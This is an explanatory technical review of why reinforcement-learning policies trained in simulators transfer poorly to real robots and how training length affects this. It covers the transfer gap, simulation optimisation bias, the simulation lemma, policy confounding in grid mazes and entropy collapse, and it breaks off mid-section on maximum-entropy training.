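# Overfitting to a Simulator: Why Reinforcement-Learning Policies Transfer Poorly and How Training Length Matters

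## Training in one environment and acting in another

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that brought more reward become more likely. This often takes hundreds of millions of actions, and physical robots are slow, expensive and breakable. Most roboticists who use the method therefore train the program in a simulator and then move the finished program to the robot.

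A simulator can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time, and a fall damages no hardware. But every simulator is an approximation, and behaviour that works well in one environment may fail in another. In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) give the example of a driving style that wins on a dry racetrack but leads to a crash on ice. With longer training, a policy can keep improving in its simulator while getting worse wherever the physics differs. Stopping sooner prevents this only in some cases.

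### A hopper with the wrong torso

The hopper is a one-legged robot in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. It has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, and the task is to make it hop forward without falling over. In *Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Ada, Ugur and Akin (2021) trained it with a torso of about 3.5 mass units, out of roughly 15 for the whole body, then tested it with torsos from 1 to 9 units.

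The hopper's state is the position and velocity of its parts. An action is a set of torques at its joints. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, and this is where torso mass enters, because the same push moves a heavy torso less. At every step the hopper earns a reward: its forward speed, plus a fixed bonus for still being upright, minus 0.001 times the sum of its squared actions. The policy is the rule, here a neural network, that maps what the hopper observes to what it does. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. For a policy π in an environment M, the expected return is

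J_M(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ].

The environment with the 3.5-unit torso is the source, S, and the one with a 6-unit torso is the target, T. A policy π has return J_S(π) in the source and J_T(π) in the target, and the transfer gap is J_S(π) − J_T(π). When the target is the physical world, people usually call it the reality gap or sim-to-real gap.

Terminology varies across the literature. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments and "performance gap" for the absolute difference in returns. It also describes the goal of transfer as making the performance gap small. Taken literally, this is too weak, because the aim is a high J_T, and a hopper that falls over at once in both environments has almost no performance gap.

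Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the source and target environments share states, actions, rewards and starting positions, and differ only in their dynamics. In real transfers, observations and rewards can differ too. A robot that steers by camera may meet lighting that the simulator never rendered, which changes its observations but not the physics. Rewards can differ when, for instance, the simulator computes them from exact contact data that no real sensor supplies. Motor lag and a weak battery count as changes in dynamics, because the same command now produces a different movement. The distinction matters when choosing a fix, since making simulated images more realistic won't help a policy control a robot whose torso is heavier than the simulated one.

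Zero-shot transfer runs a trained policy unchanged in the target environment, while fine-tuning trains it further there. A policy that performs badly zero-shot may still be a good starting point for fine-tuning, so a result about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Why endless data does not help

Overfitting usually means that a model has fitted the quirks of a finite training set, and the standard remedy is more data. A simulator can generate unlimited new episodes, but they all come from the same dynamics. A billion hops with a 3.5-unit torso determine J_S very precisely but provide no data on hopping with a 6-unit torso.

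*Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) measures how far a policy's actions fall short of the best available ones, and splits the difference in this shortfall between training and deployment into two parts. The intrinsic part comes from training on a finite number of episodes, N. Its upper bound contains a term proportional to 1/√N, so four times as many episodes halve that term. The extrinsic part comes from the change of environment. Its bound depends on the distance between the two environments' dynamics and between their distributions of starting states, but not on N. The experiments use two small grid worlds, which are much simpler than robotics tasks, but the algebra does not depend on that. The bounds don't guarantee that more episodes will close the gap, nor do they show that more episodes widen it.

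For that, the policy has to come into the picture. Le Pham Van, Tran and Gupta (2024), in *Policy Learning for Off-Dynamics RL with Deficient Support*, bound the difference between a policy's source and target performance by

γ·r_max/(1−γ)² × √( 2·E[ D_KL(P_T, P_S) ] ),

where r_max is the largest possible reward and D_KL measures how much the target's next-state probabilities P_T differ from the source's P_S. The average runs over the states and actions that this policy visits in the target. So two policies can face the same pair of environments and have very different exposure to the mismatch. A cautious hopper may stay where a heavy torso hardly matters, while a fast one may live on the edge of its balance. Since training changes where the policy goes, it can change the gap with neither environment altering at all. As a numerical forecast the bound is useless (at γ = 0.99 the factor in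 front is 9,900 times r_max), and it requires every transition possible in the target to be possible in the source.

Domain randomisation adds new dynamics to the training data by varying masses, friction or delays. However, a policy tuned on a limited sample of simulators is subject to simulation optimisation bias, which means its score is inflated on the simulators it was trained on.

### What longer training can do

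Suppose a hopper has reached a source return of 2,000 and a target return of 1,500, and training continues until the source return is 3,000. These invented figures show the cases worth separating:

| | Source return | Target return | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Later, both returns rise | 3,000 | 2,100 | 900 |
| Later, target stalls | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
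| Later, target falls | 3,000 | 900 | 2,100 |

From here on, "simulator overfitting" refers only to the last row, where further training raises source return and lowers target return. Researchers who work on the automatic design of control software for robot swarms call this pattern overdesign. When target return stalls, the extra training wastes computer time but does no harm. When both returns rise, the extra training is worthwhile, even though source return rises more.

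The gap widens in all three later rows, so a growing gap alone is not enough to show overfitting. Reporting only the final gap also leaves the effect of training length unknown. Papers need to report source and target returns at several checkpoints of the same run. If source return falls along with target return, it is more likely that training itself has become unstable.

Ada and colleagues argue that performance in the source environment does not indicate performance in the target environment, and that researchers should treat the number of training iterations as a setting to tune. The sim-to-real correlation coefficient, a common summary statistic described by Aljalbout and colleagues, can hide this problem. It is the Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores across a set of policies. If it is computed over the finished policies of ten different methods, it may be high because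 good methods beat bad ones both in simulation and on the real robot, even if the last third of every training run made real-world performance worse.

### PPO, and what an iteration is

The algorithm behind much of this work is Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In each iteration a number of simulated robots run the current policy for a fixed number of steps. For every action taken, the algorithm estimates an advantage Â, meaning how much better the action turned out than the policy's average behaviour in that state. It then makes several passes over the batch, adjusting the network so that actions with positive advantage become more probable. Write ρ for the new probability of an action divided by its old one. PPO maximises the average of

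min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Â ).

The clipping parameter ε is commonly 0.2. At that value, the training objective stops improving once a good action's probability has risen by 20% or a bad action's has fallen by 20%, so one lucky batch is less likely to change the policy a lot. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues got 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or other penalty. The negative score was mostly due to very poor performance on one task.

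Clipping restrains each update relative to the policy just before it, but not the total change over a thousand updates. At the usual setting, it therefore does not protect against a slow drift towards one simulator. Ada and colleagues try to prevent this drift by cutting the clipping parameter ε to between 0.01 and 0.05.

Many papers also report training length in iterations, which is a poor unit because the number of environment steps per iteration varies widely. In the original PPO paper, an iteration is 1,024 environment steps on Atari games, 2,048 on the MuJoCo tasks, and 16,384 or 65,536 on the humanoid tasks. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared runs of 1,500 policy updates with batches of 49,152 to a million samples, so the runs ranged from 74 million steps to 1.5 billion.

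Environment steps are a better measure of training length, but they don't show how much the policy has changed. In *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, Singh and Makhabel (2026) trained a 25 cm walking robot with 4,096 simulated copies taking 24 steps each, or 98,304 steps per iteration. Over 5,000 iterations that comes to about 491 million steps, nearly four months of robot time in two hours of computing. The 2017 MuJoCo runs used one million steps. Yet the walking robot's network was updated 20 times per iteration, or 100,000 times in all, while the settings of the 2017 runs imply 320 updates per iteration and about 156,000 in all. The run with almost 500 times the experience therefore made fewer updates. Each iteration will also usually change the policy less with a clipping range ε of 0.01 than with 0.2, so a policy that looks healthy at iteration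 1,000 under tight clipping may simply have changed less.

The right measure of training length depends on the purpose. A claim that a policy overfits "after 1,000 iterations" means little without the batch size, the number of passes and ε.

### From evolved controllers to current robots

Concern about transfer from simulation to real robots predates PPO. In the early 1990s, some roboticists began to evolve controllers with genetic algorithms, which score a population of small neural networks on a task, then copy and mutate the better ones over many generations. This took too long on real robots, so most of the work had to be done in simulation. Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that it was "a near certainty" that programs that did well on simulated robots would fail on real ones.

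In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 cm across. They measured the real robot's sensors and motors, built a simulator from the measurements, and evolved controllers under three conditions: no noise, noise at the level they had observed, and twice that level. One controller evolved without noise scored well in simulation by circling its arena endlessly, turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real Khepera never turned exactly ninety degrees, and because the controller ignored the sensors on one side, the robot ran into things.

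Too much simulated noise also hurt transfer. One light-seeking controller relied on the extra noise to push its sensor readings over a threshold, so it jittered on the spot on the real robot, which had less noise. Realistic noise gave the closest match between simulated and real behaviour, averaging 8 out of 10 for obstacle avoidance, compared with 6.2 for no noise. The researchers assigned these scores subjectively, with five runs per condition. The experiment shows that controllers depended on a simulator's quirks, but every run had the same budget of 1,000 evaluations, so it doesn't show whether longer evolution increases that dependence.

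This literature also includes an example of fine-tuning. Jakobi and colleagues describe work by Nolfi, Miglino and Parisi in which controllers for the Khepera robot transferred badly from simulation but recovered after a few more generations of evolution on the real robot.

*20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) describes the need to avoid overfitting the simulator. It reports that some simulated robots would "explode", breaking their own joints because fitness depended on distance and the fragments travelled fast. On a four-legged robot, the simulated and real scores of the best controller found in simulation differed by more than 100%. The difference was under 10% for controllers selected with the help of a few real trials, which the algorithm used to estimate where the simulator was reliable. This is strong evidence about how to choose a controller, but the comparison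 did not vary training length.

By then deep reinforcement learning was replacing evolutionary methods, and faster hardware had changed the scale of training. Rudin and colleagues took under twenty minutes to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to cross rough ground in simulation, then moved the policies to the physical machine. They chose 1,500 updates so that the policy could reach its highest performance, a criterion based on return in the training environment. They also varied friction, added sensor noise and pushed the simulated robots, so a policy trained to convergence may still transfer.

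The 2025 survey by Aljalbout and colleagues describes sim-to-real transfer as very successful, citing walking robots, dexterous hands and drones that beat human racing champions. It still counts the reality gap among the field's most pressing problems and identifies contact, soft materials and realistic sensing as the hard cases. Its six-step recipe for transfer starts with designing the simulator and ends with testing on the real robot, adjusting and retraining. For the training step, the survey recommends running many simulations in parallel but gives no advice on when to stop.

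## How optimisation exploits errors in a simulator

A policy's source return is its target return plus whatever the simulator gets wrong about it:

J_S(π) = J_T(π) + e(π).

The error e(π) is the transfer gap. Training pushes up J_S, and can do so by increasing either term. A hopper that gains 200 points by balancing better gets the same reinforcement as one that gains 200 because the simulator miscalculates friction. The error may be negative as often as positive across policies picked at random, but positive errors are over-represented among policies picked for a high J_S, much as the winning bid at an auction tends to come from someone who overestimated the item's value.

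### Two physics flaws that training found

Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, built a 1.2 kg four-legged robot and a MuJoCo simulation of it. The reward at each step is the distance the robot moves in a set direction. In early experiments, some policies earned high rewards by jittering the feet very fast, with the motors flipping between extreme commands. This moved the simulated ant forward but not the real one. The fault lay in the simulated contact between foot and floor, not in the reward, which measured the forward progress the researchers wanted. The researchers changed the softness and damping of the simulated contacts and checked that rapid jitter no longer made the simulated body slide. They also slowed the simulated motors' response, which had been too aggressive.

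The team then trained 2,304 policies in simulation under various settings, chose ten whose simulated speeds ranged from 13 to 23 cm per second, and ran each on the robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation ranked sixth on the robot. The test was small and noisy, and a trailing cable sometimes caught the robot's legs. Every policy also had 400,000 steps of training, so the result applies to choosing among finished policies and doesn't show what a shorter run would have done.

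*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour in machine learning, describes a case in which timing does matter. Researchers at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a MuJoCo world with movable boxes, ramps and walls. Hiders learned to barricade themselves in, and seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. Eventually the seekers found that they could jump from a ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent apply a force to itself even when it was not touching the ground. Hiders also learned to push a ramp into a corner at the exact angle that sent it through the wall and out of play.

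OpenAI counted six successive strategies and counterstrategies, including some that the researchers had not known their environment allowed. The agents learned box surfing after they learned to use ramps legitimately, so a shorter run would have missed box surfing. But nobody tested these agents in a second environment with correct physics. The competition also kept changing the task, so a hopper training alone may not discover strategies in the same order.

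### Why the best score is too high on average

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, put the selection effect into mathematics. They describe a simulator by its parameters ξ, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays, and treat ξ as a random draw from some distribution. A policy with network weights θ has return J(θ, ξ) in one simulator. Its average over all possible simulators is J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)]. Training has access to only n sampled simulators, so it maximises the sample average

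Ĵ_n(θ) = (1/n) · [ J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξ_n) ].

If we fix θ before drawing the simulators, this estimate is unbiased: E[Ĵ_n(θ)] = J(θ). This is no longer guaranteed if we use the same simulators both to choose θ and to score it.

Let θ* be the policy with the highest average return over all simulators. On any particular sample, the best score cannot be lower than the score of θ*, because θ* is one of the candidates:

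max Ĵ_n(θ) ≥ Ĵ_n(θ*).

Now average both sides over all possible samples. The right-hand side becomes J(θ*), which is by definition the highest value of J. Therefore

b_n = E[ max Ĵ_n(θ) ] − max E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0.

The quantity b_n is the simulation optimisation bias. The inequality follows from Jensen's inequality, because taking a maximum is convex and the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The bias is zero only if θ* is also a best policy on essentially every sample, for example if one gait were ideal for every torso mass.

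Adding simulators can reduce the bias and never increases it in expectation. Leaving out each of n + 1 simulators in turn gives n + 1 groups of n. A policy's average score over all the simulators equals the average of its scores on the groups. No single policy can therefore score higher than the average obtained by choosing the best policy for each group separately. Each group's maximum has expected value E[max Ĵ_n], so E[max Ĵ_{n+1}] ≤ E[max Ĵ_n] and b_{n+1} ≤ b_n.

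Ordinary training in one simulator is the case n = 1, where the expected bias is largest, and extra episodes leave n unchanged.

An inflated score is a different thing from a bad policy. For the second, Muratore and colleagues use the optimality gap, G(θᶜ) = J(θ*) − J(θᶜ), which is how far a candidate policy θᶜ falls short of the best possible average. If training finds the exact optimum on its sample, the expected drop from its training score to its average score across all simulators is the bias plus the expected optimality gap. Nobody can compute G directly, because it involves every possible simulator. It can be estimated from a sample as

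Ĝ_n(θᶜ) = max Ĵ_n(θ) − Ĵ_n(θᶜ),

and for a candidate fixed in advance this estimate exceeds the true gap by exactly b_n on average. SPOTA, the training procedure that the three researchers propose, stops when an upper confidence limit on the estimated gap is small enough.

### A catapult on Mars or Venus

Their worked example is a person in a catapult that is about to fire straight up. The catapult is on Venus with probability 0.7 and on Mars with probability 0.3. The person can set only the spring's extension θ, and wants to fly as low as possible. Conservation of energy gives the height

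h = k(θ − x)² / (2mg),

with mass m = 1 kg. On Mars, gravity g is 3.71 m/s², the spring stiffness k is 1,000 N/m and the pre-extension x is 0.5 m. The Venus values are 8.87, 3,000 and 1.5.

Anyone who knew the planet could set θ = x and stay on the ground. Without that knowledge, the best compromise is an extension of about 1.25 m, for an average height of 30.1 m. Suppose instead that the person samples n planets and picks the setting that works best on that sample. The formula then gives these averages, in metres:

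| Planets sampled | Height predicted from the sample | Best possible average | True average for the chosen setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30.1 | 63.8 |
| 2 | 15.8 | 30.1 | 45.5 |
| 30 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.1 |

With one sampled planet, the predicted flight height is zero, but the true height averages 63.8 m. Of that difference, 30.1 m is bias and 33.7 m is optimality gap. With 30 sampled planets, the bias and the optimality gap each fall to about 0.9 m.

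Muratore and colleagues report a bias of 0.911 m at n = 30. By their definition, this is how far the predicted optimum is below the true one. They describe it as how much higher the shot will go in reality, which is slightly inaccurate. The extra height from using the wrong setting is the optimality gap, which happens to be almost the same size in this example.

They also imitate an imperfect optimiser by adding a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15 to the chosen extension. At n = 30, they find a true optimality gap of 4.23 m and an estimated one of 4.97 m. Most of the gap comes from the added error, which reduces the height by about 3.6 m on average, according to the height formula. Sampling more planets would not remove this loss.

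The inequality concerns an average over draws, so it does not establish that the solution will perform worse on a particular robot, which may happen to be easier to control than the simulators. Muratore (2019), in *Quantifying the Transferability of Sim-to-Real Control Policies*, a blog post on the same work, overstates the result by describing the solution as guaranteed to perform worse on the real system.

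It also compares optima and does not involve training time, so a positive bias is not evidence that the last part of training did harm.

Finally, the mathematics assumes that the target comes from the same distribution as the sampled simulators. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this for a real robot. Suppose every simulator in the distribution allows an ant robot to slide forward by jittering its feet. Sampling a million simulators may bring b_n close to zero, but a policy that relies on this sliding will still fail to move the robot across a real floor.

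### How much a small error can cost

The bias formula does not relate the damage to the size of the simulator's error. The standard result that does is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the two environments differ only in their dynamics. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between their next-state probabilities, meaning the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Then, for every policy,

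|J_S(π) − J_T(π)| ≤ γε / (1−γ)².

To derive it, let Δ be the largest difference in expected return from any starting state. In one step, the dynamics error misplaces at most a share ε of the probability, and ending up in the wrong state can cost at most 1/(1−γ), the largest possible return. Beyond that, the two environments can differ by at most Δ again from the next state onwards. Everything after the first step is discounted by γ, so

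Δ ≤ γε/(1−γ) + γΔ,

and solving for Δ gives the bound. At γ = 0.99 the largest possible return is 100. With ε = 0.001, which sounds like an excellent simulator, the lemma allows an error of 9.9.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this argument counts some errors twice. Once a share of the probability has gone astray, it cannot go astray again, but the recursion keeps charging for it. (They write the error as an L1 distance, which is twice the total variation, so their version of the formula has an extra factor of one half.) Their corrected bound, in the notation used here, is

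1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−ε)).

At ε = 0.001, the new bound is 9.0, compared with 9.9 from the original lemma. The difference matters more at ε = 0.02, where the original lemma allows an error of 198, which is above the maximum possible error of 100, and the new bound allows 66.

Lobel and Parr construct a pair of environments that reaches this bound, so no tighter general bound exists. A robot version of the pair would be a hopper that earns 1 per step and never falls in the simulator, but in the target has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of falling and never getting up. Its return is 100 in the simulator and 91 in the target. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this tightness that better results will have to come from changing the objective used to train a simulator, since there is little left to gain from better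 analysis.

Total variation is a harsh measure for robotics. If a deterministic simulator puts the hopper's foot one millimetre from where it would really land, the two next states differ and ε is 1. The bound by Qian and colleagues uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart the states are. But it assumes that small changes in state produce limited changes in value, which is a poor assumption when a hopper is about to lose its balance. This bound also grows with the square of the episode length.

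The lemma holds for every policy and gives an untrained one the same ceiling of 9.9 as a fully trained one. It therefore cannot predict a decline during training, since it is compatible with a transfer gap that grows, shrinks or stays the same. The bound by Le Pham Van and colleagues can at least change during training, because it depends on which states the policy visits.

Some of the selection effect reappears when we evaluate the simulator's best policy in the target. The simulator may overestimate that policy's value by up to 9.0 and underestimate the value of the target's true best policy by up to 9.0. Lobel and Parr show that choosing the simulator's best policy instead of the target's therefore loses at most twice this bound, or 18.

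Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend this argument to a limited set of policies. The loss in the target is at most

(best target return overall − best target return within the set) + 2 × (largest |J_T − J_S| within the set).

Enlarging the set of policies can only lower the first term, since it may add a better policy, and can only raise the second, since it may add one whose performance the simulator estimates badly. In experiments on random ten-state environments, the researchers estimated the dynamics from between 5 and 50 short trajectories and then planned with the estimate. They restricted the planner by making it more short-sighted or by forcing it to take some random actions. Intermediate restrictions worked best, and the best restriction was looser when there was more data.

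A short training run is similar to such a restriction, because it reaches only policies near the starting point. However, the theorem assumes full optimisation within a fixed set of policies and gives only an upper limit on the loss. Whether target return falls depends on the path that training takes.

### What training learns first

A small calculation brings in time. It is an illustration and does not model any robot. Let a policy have two parameters, x and y, with returns

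J_S = −[ (x−1)² + 0.1(y−1)² ] and J_T = −(x−1)² − y².

In both environments, return is highest at x = 1, so x might stand for a general ability to balance. The best value of y is 1 in the source and 0 in the target, so y might stand for a timing trick that suits how the simulator models contact. Because of the factor of 0.1, the trick adds only a little to the source return.

Training starts at (0, 0) and follows the gradient of J_S, the direction of steepest improvement. After training time t, the parameters are x = 1 − e^(−2t) and y = 1 − e^(−0.2t). Balance improves ten times as fast as the trick because balance affects the source return ten times as strongly. The last column of the table gives the return in a different target, where the best y is 2 instead of 0.

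| Training time t | Source return | Target return, best y = 0 | Target return, best y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.100 | −1.000 | −5.000 |
| 0.5 | −0.217 | −0.144 | −3.764 |
| 1.05 | −0.081 | −0.051 | −3.293 |
| 5 | −0.014 | −0.400 | −1.871 |
| 20 | −0.00003 | −0.964 | −1.037 |

Return in the source rises throughout training. In the first target, return climbs from −1 to a peak of about −0.051 near t = 1.05, by which time training has achieved 93% of its total gain in the source. During the remaining 7%, return in the target falls almost all the way back to −1.

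In the second target, longer training always helps, because moving y from 0 to 1 takes it closer to 2. The simulator, starting point and training path are the same in both cases, so any stopping rule based only on the source curve would stop at the same point in both.

Speed matters as well as direction. If we move the factor of 0.1 from the y term to the x term and return to the target that favours y = 0, training picks up the trick first and target return barely improves, reaching −0.989 at best. Stopping at t = 1.4 would give the worst target return of the run, about −1.45. After that, the return climbs back towards −1 as balance finally develops.

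For training that follows the source gradient exactly, the rate of change of target return is

dJ_T/dt = ∇J_T · ∇J_S.

Target return rises until the angle between the two gradients exceeds 90 degrees, then falls. Stopping early helps when the policy learns transferable features faster than simulator quirks and those quirks reduce return in the target. PPO follows the gradient only roughly because it uses noisy samples and clips its updates. A different algorithm could therefore reach the turning point at a different time, or never reach it, with the same pair of environments.

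Optimising the wrong reward can produce the same rise and fall in performance. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised a proxy reward while tracking the true one in small environments, such as grids, trees and random networks, of up to 512 states. They varied how strongly the method optimised the proxy, which is not quite the same as varying training time. True return ended below its earlier peak in only 19.3% of the experiments.

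Their explanation is geometric. One can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Return is a linear function of those frequencies, and the achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Maximising the proxy means moving through this solid until reaching a face, then moving along the surface. The first stretch usually improves the true return too, as long as the proxy and true rewards are broadly aligned. After the path turns at an edge, the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true return.

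When the dynamics are wrong, the reward stays the same but the solid differs between source and target, so a given policy corresponds to one point in the simulator and another in the real world. The 19.3% figure therefore shows only that the turn was neither rare nor the usual outcome in the environments tested, and it does not estimate how often simulator overfitting occurs in robotics.

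## How a policy narrows as it converges

A policy can become fragile even if its simulator is perfect. Early in training it tries many actions and reaches many states. As it settles on one way of doing the task, it keeps visiting the same few states, where some of the information it once needed becomes redundant. The network can stop using that information without lowering its return in the simulator. Performance drops only when something pushes the agent off its usual path.

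A policy can itself create a misleading correlation between what the agent observes and what it should do. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding.

### A maze with a signal at the start

The main example is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent starts at one end of a small maze, where it sees a green or purple signal. A green goal and a purple goal are at the other end. The agent gets a reward of +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other goal, and −0.1 for every step. It observes its location at every step but the signal only at the start. Its network receives the last ten observations, so it can look back at the signal.

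While the agent is still wandering, its location reveals little about the signal, so it has to look back at the signal to pick the right goal. Later it learns a shortest path to each goal. It goes up and along the top after green, and down and along the bottom after purple. From then on, it is in the top row only if the signal was green. Because its location now reveals the signal, a network that ignores the signal after the first step earns just as much reward.

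The test version has a patch of ice in the middle, which makes the agent slip from the top row to the bottom row or the other way. An agent that saw green now ends up on the purple path and can no longer choose the correct goal. The agent could have taken the same route in the original maze by walking down, and a policy that still used the signal would choose the correct goal despite the ice.

### Enough information for one policy

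Let s be the full history of observations and Φ(s) the part of it that the network uses. Φ is a Markov representation if, for every state and action,

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a) and P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a).

Knowing the representation Φ(s) lets us predict the reward and the next value of Φ as well as knowing the full state s would. In the T-Maze, the smallest such representation consists of the original signal and the current location.

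A π-Markov representation meets the same two conditions, but only in the states that policy π visits and for the actions it takes there. Under the best policy, location alone is enough after the first step. For a policy that never moves, an empty representation is enough.

Suau and colleagues prove that narrowing a policy never adds to the variables it needs. If a new policy takes no action that the old one ruled out, it reaches no new states, so the same variables are enough and sometimes fewer will do. The proof strictly applies only when some actions have zero probability, which is rare in neural-network policies. But a state that turns up once in ten thousand steps has very little influence on training. The theorem shows only that a network could drop a redundant variable, not that it will.

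To detect the problem, Suau and colleagues borrow the do-operator from the study of causation. It separates seeing a value from setting it. R^π(Φ(s), a) is the reward when the policy has brought about Φ(s) by itself. R^π(do(Φ(s)), a) is the reward when someone sets Φ(s) from outside, which allows every state consistent with it, including those the policy never visits. The policy confounds the representation if, for some state and action,

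R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same mismatch occurs in the probabilities of the next Φ. An agent that walks to the green goal under the best policy always gets +1. If someone places it there by hand, it gets +1 or −1, depending on a signal that its location no longer reveals. The ice does something similar to the agent midway through the maze.

A policy can also start relying on irrelevant information. If the starting point and the sequence of actions are always the same, the agent can infer its position from the elapsed time and choose its actions by time alone.

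### PPO, DQN and the replay buffer

Suau and colleagues tested two more grid worlds. In Key2Door, the agent must collect a key near the start of a corridor and open a door at the end. It cannot see whether it has the key, but if it always starts at the same end, being near the door implies that it has the key. The test version starts it near the door without the key. In Diversion, the agent observes its column and row, and the best route stays in the top row, so observing the row becomes redundant. The test version forces it into the bottom row.

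They trained agents with PPO and with DQN (deep Q-network). DQN learns Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s, and usually picks the action with the highest value. It stores its experiences in a replay buffer, a queue that discards the oldest entry when full, and trains on random samples from it. DQN is therefore off-policy, because much of its data comes from earlier, less settled versions of the policy. PPO is on-policy and learns only from data collected by its latest version.

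The results are averages over ten random seeds. In all three worlds, PPO's return in the test version first rose with its training return, then fell as the agent committed to one trajectory. DQN stayed optimal in both versions long after it converged.

To check the cause, Suau and colleagues fed the PPO network the same history twice, once with the signal switched, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps in the T-Maze, the signal strongly affected them in the top right cell. Its influence there had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, while its influence at the starting cell had grown. The early checkpoint therefore had a response to the signal that the final one had lost.

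DQN kept its advantage with a buffer of 100,000 experiences, but its test return fell with a buffer of 10,000, because a small buffer soon contains only experiences from a few very similar policies. DQN normally reduced its share of random actions to zero over the first 20,000 steps. Keeping that share at 10% prevented this drop in the T-Maze, even with the small buffer.

The researchers replaced 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones during training. This prevented the decline in the T-Maze and helped in Diversion, but it did not prevent the decline in Key2Door.

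*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives figures that suggest why, from a slightly different Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key. The table describes the cell next to the door, for policies that take the best action with different probabilities.

| Probability of best action | Agent has the key | Advantage of moving right with key | Advantage of moving right without key |
|---|---|---|---|
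| 0.5 | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

If there are two possible actions and 20% of the agent's choices are replaced with random ones, a good policy still takes the best action 90% of the time. At that noise level, the agent almost never reaches the door without the key, so the noise produces hardly any examples of the situation in the test.

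### Why on-policy data is only part of the cause

The last two columns of the table show that PPO's transfer depended on how its updates were weighted. Suau trained PPO again on the three grid worlds, in one case weighting its updates by advantages and in the other by raw Q-values, with on-policy data in both. The agents trained on advantages did well in the test versions, and the ones trained on Q-values did poorly.

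Suppose the network uses only location. The advantage then compares an action's value with an average over all the states that share this location, and Suau shows that it equals

A(s, a) = [1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))] × [Q(s, a) − Q̃],

where Q̃ is the average value of the alternatives. The first factor shrinks the weight of whatever the agent does most often. Moving right with the key has a Q-value of 1 in every row of the table, but its advantage falls from 0.305 to 0.006. In the last row, a single attempt without the key therefore carries more than 150 times the weight of a single routine success.

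Ordinary PPO also uses advantages, but it failed in the earlier experiments because most implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, which restores the weight of the routine cases. When Suau switched this normalisation on, PPO failed the Key2Door test. Larger batches partly fixed the problem for agents trained on Q-values in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze.

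So much of PPO's decline in these mazes comes from a common implementation choice. It is unknown whether removing the normalisation would help a walking robot, and Suau draws no conclusion about more complex tasks.

### How randomness disappears during training

The usual measure of a policy's randomness is its entropy. In a state s it is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log₂ π(a|s),

summed over the possible actions. A policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit. At 90% and 10% it has 0.47 bits, and if it always takes the same action it has none. Robot policies often draw each motor command from a normal distribution, where halving the standard deviation removes one bit.

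A policy's entropy usually falls during training. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this to updates that raise the probability of good actions that are already likely, and finds that PPO's repeated passes over each batch strengthen the effect. *ENVS* (2026) points out that the decline also compounds, because each new batch comes from a policy that is already narrower. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a language-model search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps.

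Similar evidence comes from continuous control. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) examined a late checkpoint from one PPO training run on a simulated leg and found that, without a reward for entropy, the average gradient was still narrowing the spread of actions.

Entropy doesn't fall in every run. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) reports language-model runs in which it grew as training collapsed. Low entropy also doesn't always mean that the agent visits few states. A deterministic policy can still reach a wide range of states if its starting positions vary or the environment is noisy, which is why overriding PPO's actions could help.

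### What maximum-entropy training guarantees

One response is to pay the policy for staying random. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximises

J(π; p, r) = E[ Σ r(s, a) + α·H(π(·|s)) ],

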